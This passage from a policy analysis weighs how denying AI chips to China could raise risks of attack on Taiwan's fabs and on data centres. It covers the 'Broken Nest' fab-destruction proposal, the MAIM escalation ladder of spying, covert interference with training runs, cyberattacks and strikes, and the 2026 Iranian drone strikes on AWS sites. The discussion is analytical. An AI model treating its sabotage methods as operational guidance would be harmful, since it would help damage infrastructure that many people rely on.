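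The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) was calmer in its annual threat assessment, published in March 2026. It said Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timeline for unification. ODNI thought Beijing would probably keep working towards unification without open conflict. It also said Chinese officials recognised that an amphibious invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

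The Pentagon was describing what China wants its forces to be able to do, and ODNI was describing what China's leaders plan to do, so they could both be right. Xi reportedly ordered the armed forces to be ready by 2027, but that is also a goal for capability rather than a decision to attack. In Fox News' *US intel softens on China threat*, Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, said that intentions can change overnight and that spending and equipment were the real issue. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) cites some of that equipment, including civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles.

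ODNI's assessment gave no probability of war, and the public version doesn't explain its reasoning, as The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted. The newspaper also said the assessment came out as Trump was taking a more conciliatory tone towards China. A critique in The National Interest (2026) said the assessment hedged on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis.

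The assessment's passage on Taiwan treats the loss of chips as a consequence of war and doesn't address whether chips might be a motive for attacking. It also describes Beijing's plans in early 2026, when controls were partial and Washington was still approving large sales, so it can't show what Beijing would do after a complete cut-off.

### Invasion, blockade and limited disruption

ODNI's judgement was about invasion, but Beijing could instead blockade Taiwan by stopping ships and aircraft. It could also attempt a limited disruption, such as a cyberattack on the power grid, sabotage at a fab or a few weeks of intrusive cargo inspections.

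| Action | What Beijing might gain | How much AI chips would add to the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Control of Taiwan | Little, unless the decision was already close |
| Blockade | Political concessions or surrender | Some, because it would also stop chip exports |
| Limited disruption | Slower American AI, or a warning to Taipei | Possibly most of the motive |

Delaying American AI could hardly justify a gamble as large as an invasion. Steve Tsang, a China scholar at SOAS University of London, describes Xi as cautious. He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that Xi would go to war only if he expected Taiwan to surrender without a fight, or expected to win even if the United States intervened. Chip denial does little to make Xi expect either outcome.

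A blockade would let Beijing seek political concessions and hold up chip shipments at the same time, and Beijing could lift it if the risks grew. But the research firm Rhodium Group estimates that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or fighting. Chip shortages could cost the industries that depend on them as much as $1.6 trillion a year in revenue. Many companies in those industries are Chinese or sell to China, so Beijing would share the losses.

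Chip denial probably raises the risk of limited disruption more than the risk of other kinds of attack. Limited disruption would not bring Beijing any closer to governing Taiwan, so Beijing would have much less reason to attempt it without the AI race. It would also take fewer resources than a blockade, and Beijing might be able to deny responsibility. But American companies depend so heavily on Taiwan that Washington might treat even a short stoppage in chip production as an attack on the US economy. Even a power cut could therefore lead to a war that Beijing had been trying to avoid.

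## What seizing, disabling or destroying Taiwan's fabs would achieve

An attack on Taiwan could leave its fabs working under Chinese control, intact but idle, or in ruins. The coalition would lose its main supply of AI chips in each case, but China would gain chips only if it could run the fabs. American strategists have mostly worried about capture, and some have proposed destroying the fabs to prevent it. If chip denial had already cut China off from the best chips, destroying the fabs would deprive only the coalition of them, so threatening to do so could encourage an attack instead of deterring it.

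### What a fab needs to keep running

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "not operable". Making a chip takes hundreds of precise steps, and TSMC relies on foreign companies for many of them. According to NBC Bay Area, the factories need a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and fault diagnosis.

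The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Washington could shut down captured fabs without force by forbidding companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to support them. These three American companies make tools that deposit microscopically thin layers of material or find tiny defects. Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan even if the island united peacefully with China.

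The extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which weigh about 180 tonnes each, need the most care. People familiar with the machines told Bloomberg that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC's staff do some routine maintenance, so the machines might run for a while after ASML's engineers left.

In May 2024 Bloomberg also reported that ASML could shut the machines down remotely, in an article the Bangkok Post carried as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when they asked what would happen in an invasion. The sources were anonymous, and ASML and TSMC declined to comment. The shut-off covers only EUV machines, so it would not stop the older production lines. If it needs a working connection, China could block it by cutting Taiwan's undersea cables. ASML can detect when a machine loses contact,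 according to All About Industries' *ASML Reportedly Delivers Chip Machinery to China*, but that does not mean it could then stop the machine.

A fab also needs electricity and skilled people. Taiwan imports most of its energy, so a blockade would threaten the power supply. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason studied the problem for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Some of those employees know things about production that nobody has written down. Chinese forces could stop them from leaving, but making them work carefully would be much harder.

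### What China could gain from capture

If China could run TSMC's fabs normally, it would no longer be short of advanced processors. Yadav and Reason think this could let Chinese AI overtake American AI, but only if the engineers cooperated and foreign supplies continued. Neither seems likely after an invasion. China would also need high-bandwidth memory from South Korea.

China could still gain something by capturing the fabs. It might find finished chips, half-made wafers and the patterned plates used to print existing designs. It would also get EUV machines to study, even if they no longer worked, though studying them would leave it a long way from making its own. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives in June 2026 that one EUV machine might already be operating in China, which ASML denied. US officials who worry that much about one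 machine would worry far more about China capturing a large part of TSMC's fleet.

China would probably find the older production lines easier to use. Huawei's 2023 smartphone contained chips made in China with older ASML machines and American tools, so Chinese engineers already know similar equipment. Years of chip denial could make captured lines more valuable to China, because its fabs would have learned to manage without foreign spare parts and service.

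The table shows the likely effects on AI if the coalition had already cut China off completely.

| State of the fabs | Effect on China's AI | Effect on the coalition's AI | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured and working | Large gain in chips | Loss of the main chip supply | Until parts or skilled staff run out |
| Idle | Little direct loss | Loss of the main chip supply | Months after normal trade resumes |
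| Destroyed | Little direct loss | Loss of the main chip supply | Years |

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed a way to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan without threatening a war between the United States and China. McKinney and Harris thought China could probably overrun Taiwan even if American forces intervened. They therefore favoured deterrence by punishment (persuading an attacker that success would do it more harm than good) over the usual alternative, deterrence by denial (persuading an attacker that it would fail).

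"Broken Nest", a paper by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposes that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades. China made only 6 per cent of the chips it used in 2020, so McKinney and Harris expected its high-tech industries to stop mid-war and the economic damage to last for years. China's government would have a lot to fear from that, because it bases its legitimacy on growth and order.

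To make the threat believable, they suggested a mechanism that would trigger automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers and give them refuge. Taiwan could also announce plans to fire missiles at fabs on the mainland, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while Washington prepared a ban on chip exports to China.

Taiwan would have to plan for guerrilla warfare and for destroying an industry that provides about a fifth of its economic output, according to the Stimson Center. In return, the United States would make it easier for China to wait, by stating clearly that it had no plans to support Taiwanese independence. This part of the proposal has received less attention, but it addresses China's fear that Taiwan is slipping away, which the threat alone would not.

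McKinney and Harris cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its iron ore mines if Germany invaded. Germany needed the ore for its war industry. The precedent is weaker for chips that China can no longer buy.

### From deterrence to American threats

The article was the War College's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed*. Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later chose as Undersecretary of Defense for Policy, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched.

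Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said he didn't think the United States would ever allow China to take Taiwan's chip factories intact (Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*). He repeated the point in March 2023, saying the factories would make China "like the new OPEC of silicon chips". Semafor's *The US would destroy Taiwan's chip plants if China invades* reported that he compared the situation to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany, which killed more than 1,000 French sailors.

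O'Brien's comparison is about keeping an asset from an enemy after deterrence has failed. McKinney and Harris wanted a threat that nobody would have to carry out. They also said their strategy depended on the United States doing nothing that China would see as an act of war, so American bombing of the fabs would contradict it.

### Sabotage, evacuation and stockpiles

Yadav and Reason consider damaging a few essential machines more credible than demolishing whole fabs, because Taiwan could repair the machines if it won. They think Taiwan should wait to damage them until it is close to defeat, but waiting would risk letting Chinese troops reach the fabs first. Engineers inside the fabs might also decide for themselves whether to act, whatever the government had ordered.

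Evacuating the engineers would be difficult. Taiwan would have to identify the ones China could not replace and hold out long enough to move them. Their absence would reduce output while Taiwan needed money for the war, and some might never return. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that the White House had a worst-case plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers and destroy the company's facilities. Taiwan's security chief denied that such plans were being prepared, and its defence minister said the military's war games had never included an evacuation (Taiwan News).

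Stockpiles would reduce the harm from losing the fabs without damaging anything in Taiwan. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that a confidential 2022 McKinsey study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body, found that many large American technology companies had enough chips for several months. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks to run out within weeks in a blockade. A few weeks of disruption might therefore do little harm to companies with large stocks, but a year of disruption would exhaust even several months' supply.

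### Objections in Taipei and Washington

Defense Priorities says a deterrent has to be severe and believable. If Taiwan thought it could win, it would want working fabs to pay for the war and the recovery afterwards. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan would need advanced chips for its own missiles. If Taiwan were losing, destroying the fabs would leave its people poorer without saving them. A mechanism that destroyed the fabs automatically might overcome this reluctance, but a false alarm could ruin the economy.

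Washington could not rely on Taiwan's consent either. The Taiwanese commentator Hioe (2023) argues that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war and that Taiwan's forces would resist it. In May 2023 the American congressman Seth Moulton gave the example of telling China that "we're gonna blow up TSMC" if it invaded, though he said this was not necessarily the best strategy (Taipei Times, 2023). Taiwan's defence minister replied that the armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility.

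China has used the idea in its propaganda. In February 2023 its state media began discussing an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister repeated the phrase the next month. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that such talk makes Taiwanese people less willing to trust the United States or to fight.

Critics add that the threat cannot deter a government that does not want Taiwan for its fabs, and The National Interest cites the Taiwan crises of 1954–55 and 1958, which predate the fabs. There is some evidence that China does want them. A senior Chinese government economist said in June 2022 that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia (TechSpot's *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"*), but the remark was not a policy announcement.

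Threatening to destroy the fabs could deter Beijing even if it wanted Taiwan for other reasons, because losing them would make conquest less attractive. A stronger objection is that Beijing should expect the fabs to stop anyway once foreign suppliers withdraw. Destroying them would then only prolong the interruption.

### What the world would lose

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. The estimate covers much more than the loss of chips. Bloomberg assumes that trade between the two countries stops, that American allies and China impose 50 per cent tariffs on each other, and that ports close and markets fall. It also assumes that nobody uses nuclear weapons or attacks the American or Chinese homeland. The estimate leaves out any Chinese ban on critical mineral exports, which would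 raise the cost.

Bloomberg Economics' blockade estimate is a better guide to the loss of the fabs alone, because most of the damage comes from missing chips. Losing Taiwan's production would remove 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. The model assumes that production falls about as much as chip supply, by 60 per cent for smartphones and other advanced electronics and by 30 per cent for cars and home electronics. This is a pessimistic assumption, because some companies could use substitutes or redesign their products. The modelled blockade lasts a year, though Bloomberg Economics expects a real one to end much sooner.

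On its site Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace, a research group, gives a much lower estimate for a blockade. The McKinsey report covers the loss of Taiwanese chips but doesn't specify a blockade as the cause.

| Estimate | World output | China's output | American output |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (Bloomberg Economics) | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% |
| Year-long blockade (Bloomberg Economics) | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% |
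| Blockade (Vision of Humanity) | −2.8% | −7% | Not given |
| Loss of Taiwanese chips (McKinsey, in Mickle) | Not given | −16% | −11% |

The two blockade estimates for the world differ by almost a factor of two, and neither is precise. Rhodium Group has warned that crucial data on chip supply are not public and that the knock-on effects are very hard to estimate, in a passage quoted by Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*

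These estimates don't distinguish idle fabs from destroyed ones. Either would cost the world about the same in the first year, but idle fabs could recover after that. Bloomberg Economics thinks restarting exports could take months if the fabs had stopped for lack of supplies.

Replacing destroyed fabs would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and the fab had made its first Nvidia AI chip by October 2025. TSMC committed to a second Arizona fab in 2022 and expects mass production there in late 2027. That is about five years for each fab, in peacetime and with TSMC's experienced staff available. Mickle reports that spending $200 billion on American chip plants through 2030 would still leave the United States with only about 10 per cent of world production.

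Rebuilding many fabs at once would also mean waiting for lithography machines. ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines by May 2024 and about 340 by June 2026, or fewer than 70 a year between those dates. If TSMC owns about half of the machines in operation, as Yadav and Reason's figure suggests, replacing TSMC's share would take ASML's entire output for more than two years.

### How the loss would fall on each side's AI

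If Taiwan's fabs stopped under the controls in force in late 2026, both sides would lose AI chips. China would lose imported Nvidia chips and the growth of the foreign data centres it rents from, because most of the chips for both come from Taiwan. Under complete denial, China would have lost all of that before any attack on the fabs.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect on the coalition's lead. Suppose the coalition has 100 units of AI compute and adds 55 a year, 50 of them from Taiwan. China has 15 units and adds 5 a year from its own fabs. In the third row, war also cuts China's chip production by 30 per cent, matching the overall chip shortfall that Bloomberg Economics assumes for Chinese manufacturing.

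| After two years | Coalition | China | Coalition's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's fabs keep working | 210 | 25 | 8.4 to 1 |
| They stop, and China's fabs are unaffected | 110 | 25 | 4.4 to 1 |
| They stop, and China's output falls by 30% | 110 | 22 | 5 to 1 |

Stopping the fabs roughly halves the coalition's lead, which gains China time but still leaves it far behind. If the coalition had stopped adding compute as part of a self-binding pause, it would have 100 units whether or not the fabs worked.

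### A threat that promises what the attacker wants

The "Broken Nest" threat depends on China needing TSMC. Liu saw this dependence as a deterrent to war in 2022, when China provided about 10 per cent of the company's revenue, according to *TSMC 'non-operable' if China invades Taiwan*. Chip denial would remove the part of this dependence that matters most for AI.

If Beijing's main aim were to slow American AI, a Taiwanese promise to destroy the fabs would make an attack more attractive. China could stop production for a few months with a blockade, but destroying the fabs would stop it for years. If the destruction were automatic, a beach landing could trigger it before Chinese troops reached the fabs, and so could a cyberattack that made the system falsely detect an invasion.

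The threat would still deter a Chinese government that cared more about the wider economy. China still needs Taiwan's ordinary chips, and estimates covering both countries show it would lose a larger share of its output than the United States would. Threatening to destroy only the most advanced fabs would therefore be a poor deterrent, because their loss would hurt American AI the most while sparing many of the chips Chinese factories still buy.

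The coalition would still need to stop China from running captured fabs, since a working one could undermine any pause. Withdrawing foreign support and shutting down the EUV machines could do much to prevent this, while leaving Taiwan able to restart production if it survived. The coalition could make halting the fabs less useful to Beijing by storing finished AI chips and building more packaging plants outside Taiwan.

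## Sabotage of data centres

An excluded state that wanted to reduce the coalition's existing computing power, and not just its supply of new chips, would have to attack the coalition's data centres through cyberattacks, covert damage or military force. A state that expects to catch up has little reason to take that risk. But chip denial makes catching up harder, so slowing the leader down may start to look like the better option.

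### Why data centres are exposed

Developers concentrate the chips that train frontier models in a few very large buildings. These buildings need about as much electricity as a city and turn nearly all of it into heat, so they can't run for long without power and cooling. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that the buildings' size and heat make them hard to put underground, out of reach of ordinary weapons. They also describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax".

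AI data centres are conspicuous and expensive. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. At that price, the five-gigawatt complex planned in Abu Dhabi, within 200 miles of Iran, would put at least $250 billion in one place.

However, a developer would keep what it had learned if an attacker destroyed its data centre. A trained model is a file, and developers can keep copies elsewhere and save their progress during training. The developer would lose chips and time, and how much time would depend partly on whether TSMC could still make replacements. An attack on data centres would therefore do more lasting harm if Taiwan's fabs had stopped too.

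### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

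Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to act first, to stop a project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The proposal includes an escalation ladder in which a state would first spy on a rival's project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, then launch open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply would be a last resort. Escalating gradually would show the rival how alarmed the other state was and give it chances to stop.

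Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also proposed ways to make these threats less likely to start a war. Governments would discuss which AI projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival suspected a rush to build superintelligence. Inspections would help governments distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections could eventually replace much of the spying and sabotage.

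In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney separates a prediction from advice that is easy to confuse with it. The prediction is that threats of sabotage will slow AI development whether or not anyone plans it, and this could be right even if the advice is bad. The advice is that governments should make such a system work because it is the safest way to reach superintelligence.

### How chip denial adds to the motive

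*Superintelligence Strategy* combines the threat of sabotage with limits on the spread of advanced chips. The limits are meant chiefly to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they need not widen the gap between the great powers. Denying chips to China would widen that gap, and MAIM predicts that a state will use sabotage to keep a rival from getting far ahead.

Delaney lists China's ability to follow closely behind American developers as a reason it might not attack them. If China could copy new methods or steal trained models, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. But he adds that China's shortage of compute could keep it from competing even if it had the same models. Complete chip denial would worsen that shortage and so remove one of the better reasons to expect restraint.

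Hendrycks and Khoja recognise a similar danger in Russia's case. They write that countries with weak AI programmes might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting rivals' projects or stealing those rivals' best models. China is much stronger in AI than Russia, but successful chip denial would bring it closer to Russia's position.

China would still have reason to fear retaliation in kind. In the previous section's invented example, the coalition has 210 units of compute after two years and China has 25. If each side then destroyed 20 of the other's units, the coalition would have 190 and China 5, so the coalition's compute would go from 8.4 times China's to 38 times. China would do better with covert sabotage that the coalition could not confidently trace to it.

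*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage of data centres infeasible. A state could then threaten only missile attacks, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Chip denial could put China in that position sooner if the best cyberattack tools came to depend on frontier AI it lacked.

### How long an attack would delay a rival

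Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, researchers at the American think tank RAND, argued in 2025 that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing its AI project. A state that stopped out of fear would lose about as much as one that was attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid the loss. David Abecassis argued in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage works only if outsiders can detect a stage of AI progress at which stopping a project would prevent superintelligence.

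Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project permanently. A state that expected attacks would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is plausible, but weaker than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

Past attacks on weapons programmes mostly only delayed them. Barnett and Scher mention Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at a plant in Norway that made heavy water for German nuclear research, but the plant was working again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water.

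Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's roughly 9,000 uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran soon replaced them. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed the programme range from almost no time to about two years.

Estimates similarly differed after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. Iran then kept international inspectors away from the bombed sites, which made it harder for other governments to know what had happened to its enriched uranium. An attack on an AI project could likewise leave the attacker less able to tell whether it needed to attack again.

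A short delay might matter more in AI than it did in Iran. ChinaTalk's estimate put Chinese laboratories six or seven months behind American ones. A six-month interruption to American development would nearly close that gap if the Chinese laboratories kept their pace. It would close less of it if chip denial had slowed them.

### The attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

Iranian strikes in March 2026 provided the first real evidence of what military attacks do to large commercial data centres. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel opened a new war against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed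 military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

AWS divides each region into separate zones with their own power and cooling, so customers can keep working if one fails. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates, more than the design allowed for. Banks, payment companies and a ride-sharing service reported disruption. Fire, power loss and the water used to fight the fires all contributed to the damage.

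More than six months after the Iranian strikes, an AWS facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and AWS had not said when repairs would be finished. Some customers' data could not be recovered (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Compared with Stuxnet, the interruption looks long for such a small attack.

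The first attack alone may not explain the long outage. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. If that claim was even partly true, the site was damaged more than once. Nearby fighting would also make any owner slow to rebuild, and Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the Emirates during the war.

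Amazon's customers could move to other regions, and the company's business elsewhere carried on. A frontier developer with most of its chips at one site could not move so easily, because few other data centres would have enough spare chips. Spreading its chips across several sites would give it more protection but would make a single large training run harder to organise.

The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain facility because it handled work for the American military. AWS would not comment on the claim. Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop superintelligence, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether China would strike American data centres in peacetime.

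Iran's attacks are more informative about data centres in other countries. Iran could not easily reach the United States, so it hit American companies in neighbouring states. The coalition's developers might face the same problem if they used data centres in countries that were easier to attack than America and less able to retaliate. Investors have noticed this danger. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times said that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi complex, and that Emirati officials had suggested building underground and installing drone defences.

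### Knowing when to attack

A state planning to sabotage a dangerous AI project must first recognise one. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Arnold also points out that several laboratories may be working at once and that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. He adds that the spying itself can cause a crisis, for example if a rival steals research while claiming only to monitor it.

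He worries that a government might miss a breakthrough, or that it might see China collecting chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack. False alarms would be common if real breakthroughs were rare. For example, if a rival has a 5 per cent chance of starting a decisive project in a given year, and intelligence services would detect 80 per cent of such projects but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without one, about 70 per cent of their alarms would be false. These figures are illustrative, but even fairly good intelligence would be a weak basis for bombing a nuclear power.

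Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and they propose inspections to reduce the danger. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a government that had publicly committed itself to sabotage would be under more pressure to act on an uncertain warning than one that had not.

Governments would also have to decide how much progress was too much. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique written with Delaney, that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI has no obvious equivalent. Delaney adds that the leader could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war.

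*Superintelligence Strategy* sets its red line at AI research that no longer needs people, with large numbers of AI systems designing their successors. Abecassis objects that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a red line can work without being exact. For example, nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before Washington responded with force, and no rival has tested that threshold.

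That comparison helps less than it seems to, because an increasingly automated laboratory is harder to notice than a failed power grid. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for developers. If so, companies are moving gradually towards the line, and two governments could disagree in good faith about whether they have crossed it.

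### Attacks on home soil

After Hendrycks and Khoja replied to RAND's criticism, Mazarr continued it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that both would be unlikely to start such a war over an uncertain threshold, and that constant readiness to do so would leave them on a hair trigger.

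An attacker might well have to hit hundreds of sites to cripple a country's whole AI industry, though it might need to hit only a few to interrupt the country's most advanced training project, at least while developers keep their best chips concentrated. But even a single missile strike on an American data centre would be an attack on the United States, and a Chinese leader could not count on Washington to treat it as limited.

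Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotaging a superintelligence project as self-defence, because they think the project threatens other states' survival. They expect governments to accept this once they understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Governments might change their minds, but it would be dangerous for one to act on this view before its rival accepted it. Beijing might sabotage an American project to stop what it saw as a bid for world domination, and Washington might see an unprovoked attack on a private company.

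Covert sabotage could also lead a government to punish the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack, because the prospect of losing a project is enough to deter. But a government that suffered an attack would still look for someone to blame. Delaney notes that Russia might have more reason than China to attempt sabotage. The coalition could therefore punish China for a Russian attack. After a chip cut-off, it might even mistake an accidental fire for Chinese sabotage.

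Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage severe enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. The estimates are one researcher's judgements. The second would be lower if China expected the United States to fight, and chip denial would probably raise it.

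Some experts doubt the premise. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of the hype about AI's effects on deterrence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. He thinks most reports from China show that experts there expect the same. If they are right, the motive for sabotage is weak.

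Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants Washington to hide, disperse and defend its data centres, so that nobody could expect to gain from striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two of his RAND colleagues, makes a similar case for resilience. Hiding and defending data centres is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice to leave them visible and vulnerable. Dispersed and hidden data centres would be safer from attack but harder to inspect, which is a serious drawback for a coalition that needs to convince Beijing of its own pause.

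The coalition might also attack data centres itself. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for an international ban on frontier development whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report by Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that the American government should consider striking Chinese data centres if China unexpectedly came close to artificial general intelligence first. A coalition that failed to stop Chinese AI by withholding chips would also have to decide whether to strike. Chinese leaders who read such proposals could reasonably fear that strikes would follow a chip cut-off.

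### Whether a self-binding pause removes the motive

If the coalition stopped its own frontier training, an attacker would have few large training runs left to interrupt. If Beijing could verify the pause, it would lose most of the motive for sabotage that MAIM describes and have less reason to attack Taiwan.

However, the data centres would remain, and China might want to destroy them during the pause, when an attack would do the most to prevent a sudden restart. China would be most tempted if the coalition kept adding chips while denying them to China, since each year of the pause would then increase the advantage the coalition could gain by breaking it. Limiting the coalition's own chips would reduce this temptation and make its pause more convincing.

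A pause could also make the red line clearer. The draft treaty by Scher, Barnett and colleagues would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, which is much easier to define than research that no longer needs people. Inspectors could report a suspected violation before anyone considered sabotage. Without inspectors, each side would still have to guess what was happening in the other's data centres, and the coalition's promise to pause might make a suspicious training run look more threatening than it would during an open race.

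China could have a reason for sabotage even if it believed the pause was real. It might damage data centres to make the coalition lift the chip cut-off, much as it has restricted mineral exports to resist new controls. Attacking a data centre that serves banks and hospitals could put as much pressure on the coalition as attacking one that trains frontier models, and a pause would not reduce the number of such data centres.

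## Sudden or gradual denial, stockpiles and the pressure to act early

A coalition has to decide how quickly to cut off chips. If it announces the cut-off in advance or tightens it in stages, the excluded state can stockpile chips and start replacing the supply it will lose, which weakens the denial. If it stops everything at once, the denial is more effective, but the excluded state's leaders may conclude that their position will only get worse. That belief drives preventive war, and it would also make sabotage look more worthwhile.

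### A two-year example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coalition has 100 units of compute and the excluded state has 20. The coalition's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The excluded state relies on its own fabs and some smuggling, and its compute grows by a factor of 1.3 each year.

| | Coalition | Excluded state | Excluded state as a share of the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
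| At the start | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| After two years, coalition keeps growing | 625 | 33.8 | 5.4% |
| After two years, coalition caps itself at 100 | 100 | 33.8 | 33.8% |

The excluded state ends up with 33.8 units in both cases, so the denial is equally strict. But if the coalition keeps growing, the excluded state's relative position falls by almost three-quarters in two years, and leaders who foresaw this would have a reason to act early. If the coalition caps itself, they gain by waiting.

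Under the cap, the coalition has reason to worry instead, because its lead shrinks from 5:1 to about 3:1, and at the same rates the excluded state would draw level in just over six years. Coalition officials would therefore want to tighten the denial or get the excluded state to accept a matching cap. They would also have to watch the excluded state's total compute. If a dangerous training run needed 30 units, that state would have enough after about a year and a half, whatever the coalition did with its own chips.

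Suppose the coalition gives notice, and the excluded state uses the time to buy 10 extra units while its other supplies stay the same. After two years it has 43.8 units, a level it would otherwise have reached a year later. The extra chips raise its share from 33.8 to 43.8 per cent if the coalition is capped, but only from 5.4 to 7 per cent, too little to reassure anyone, if the coalition keeps growing. Giving notice therefore reduces a capped coalition's lead much more, and such a coalition has less need to give it because the cap already provides most of the reassurance.

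### What the example leaves out

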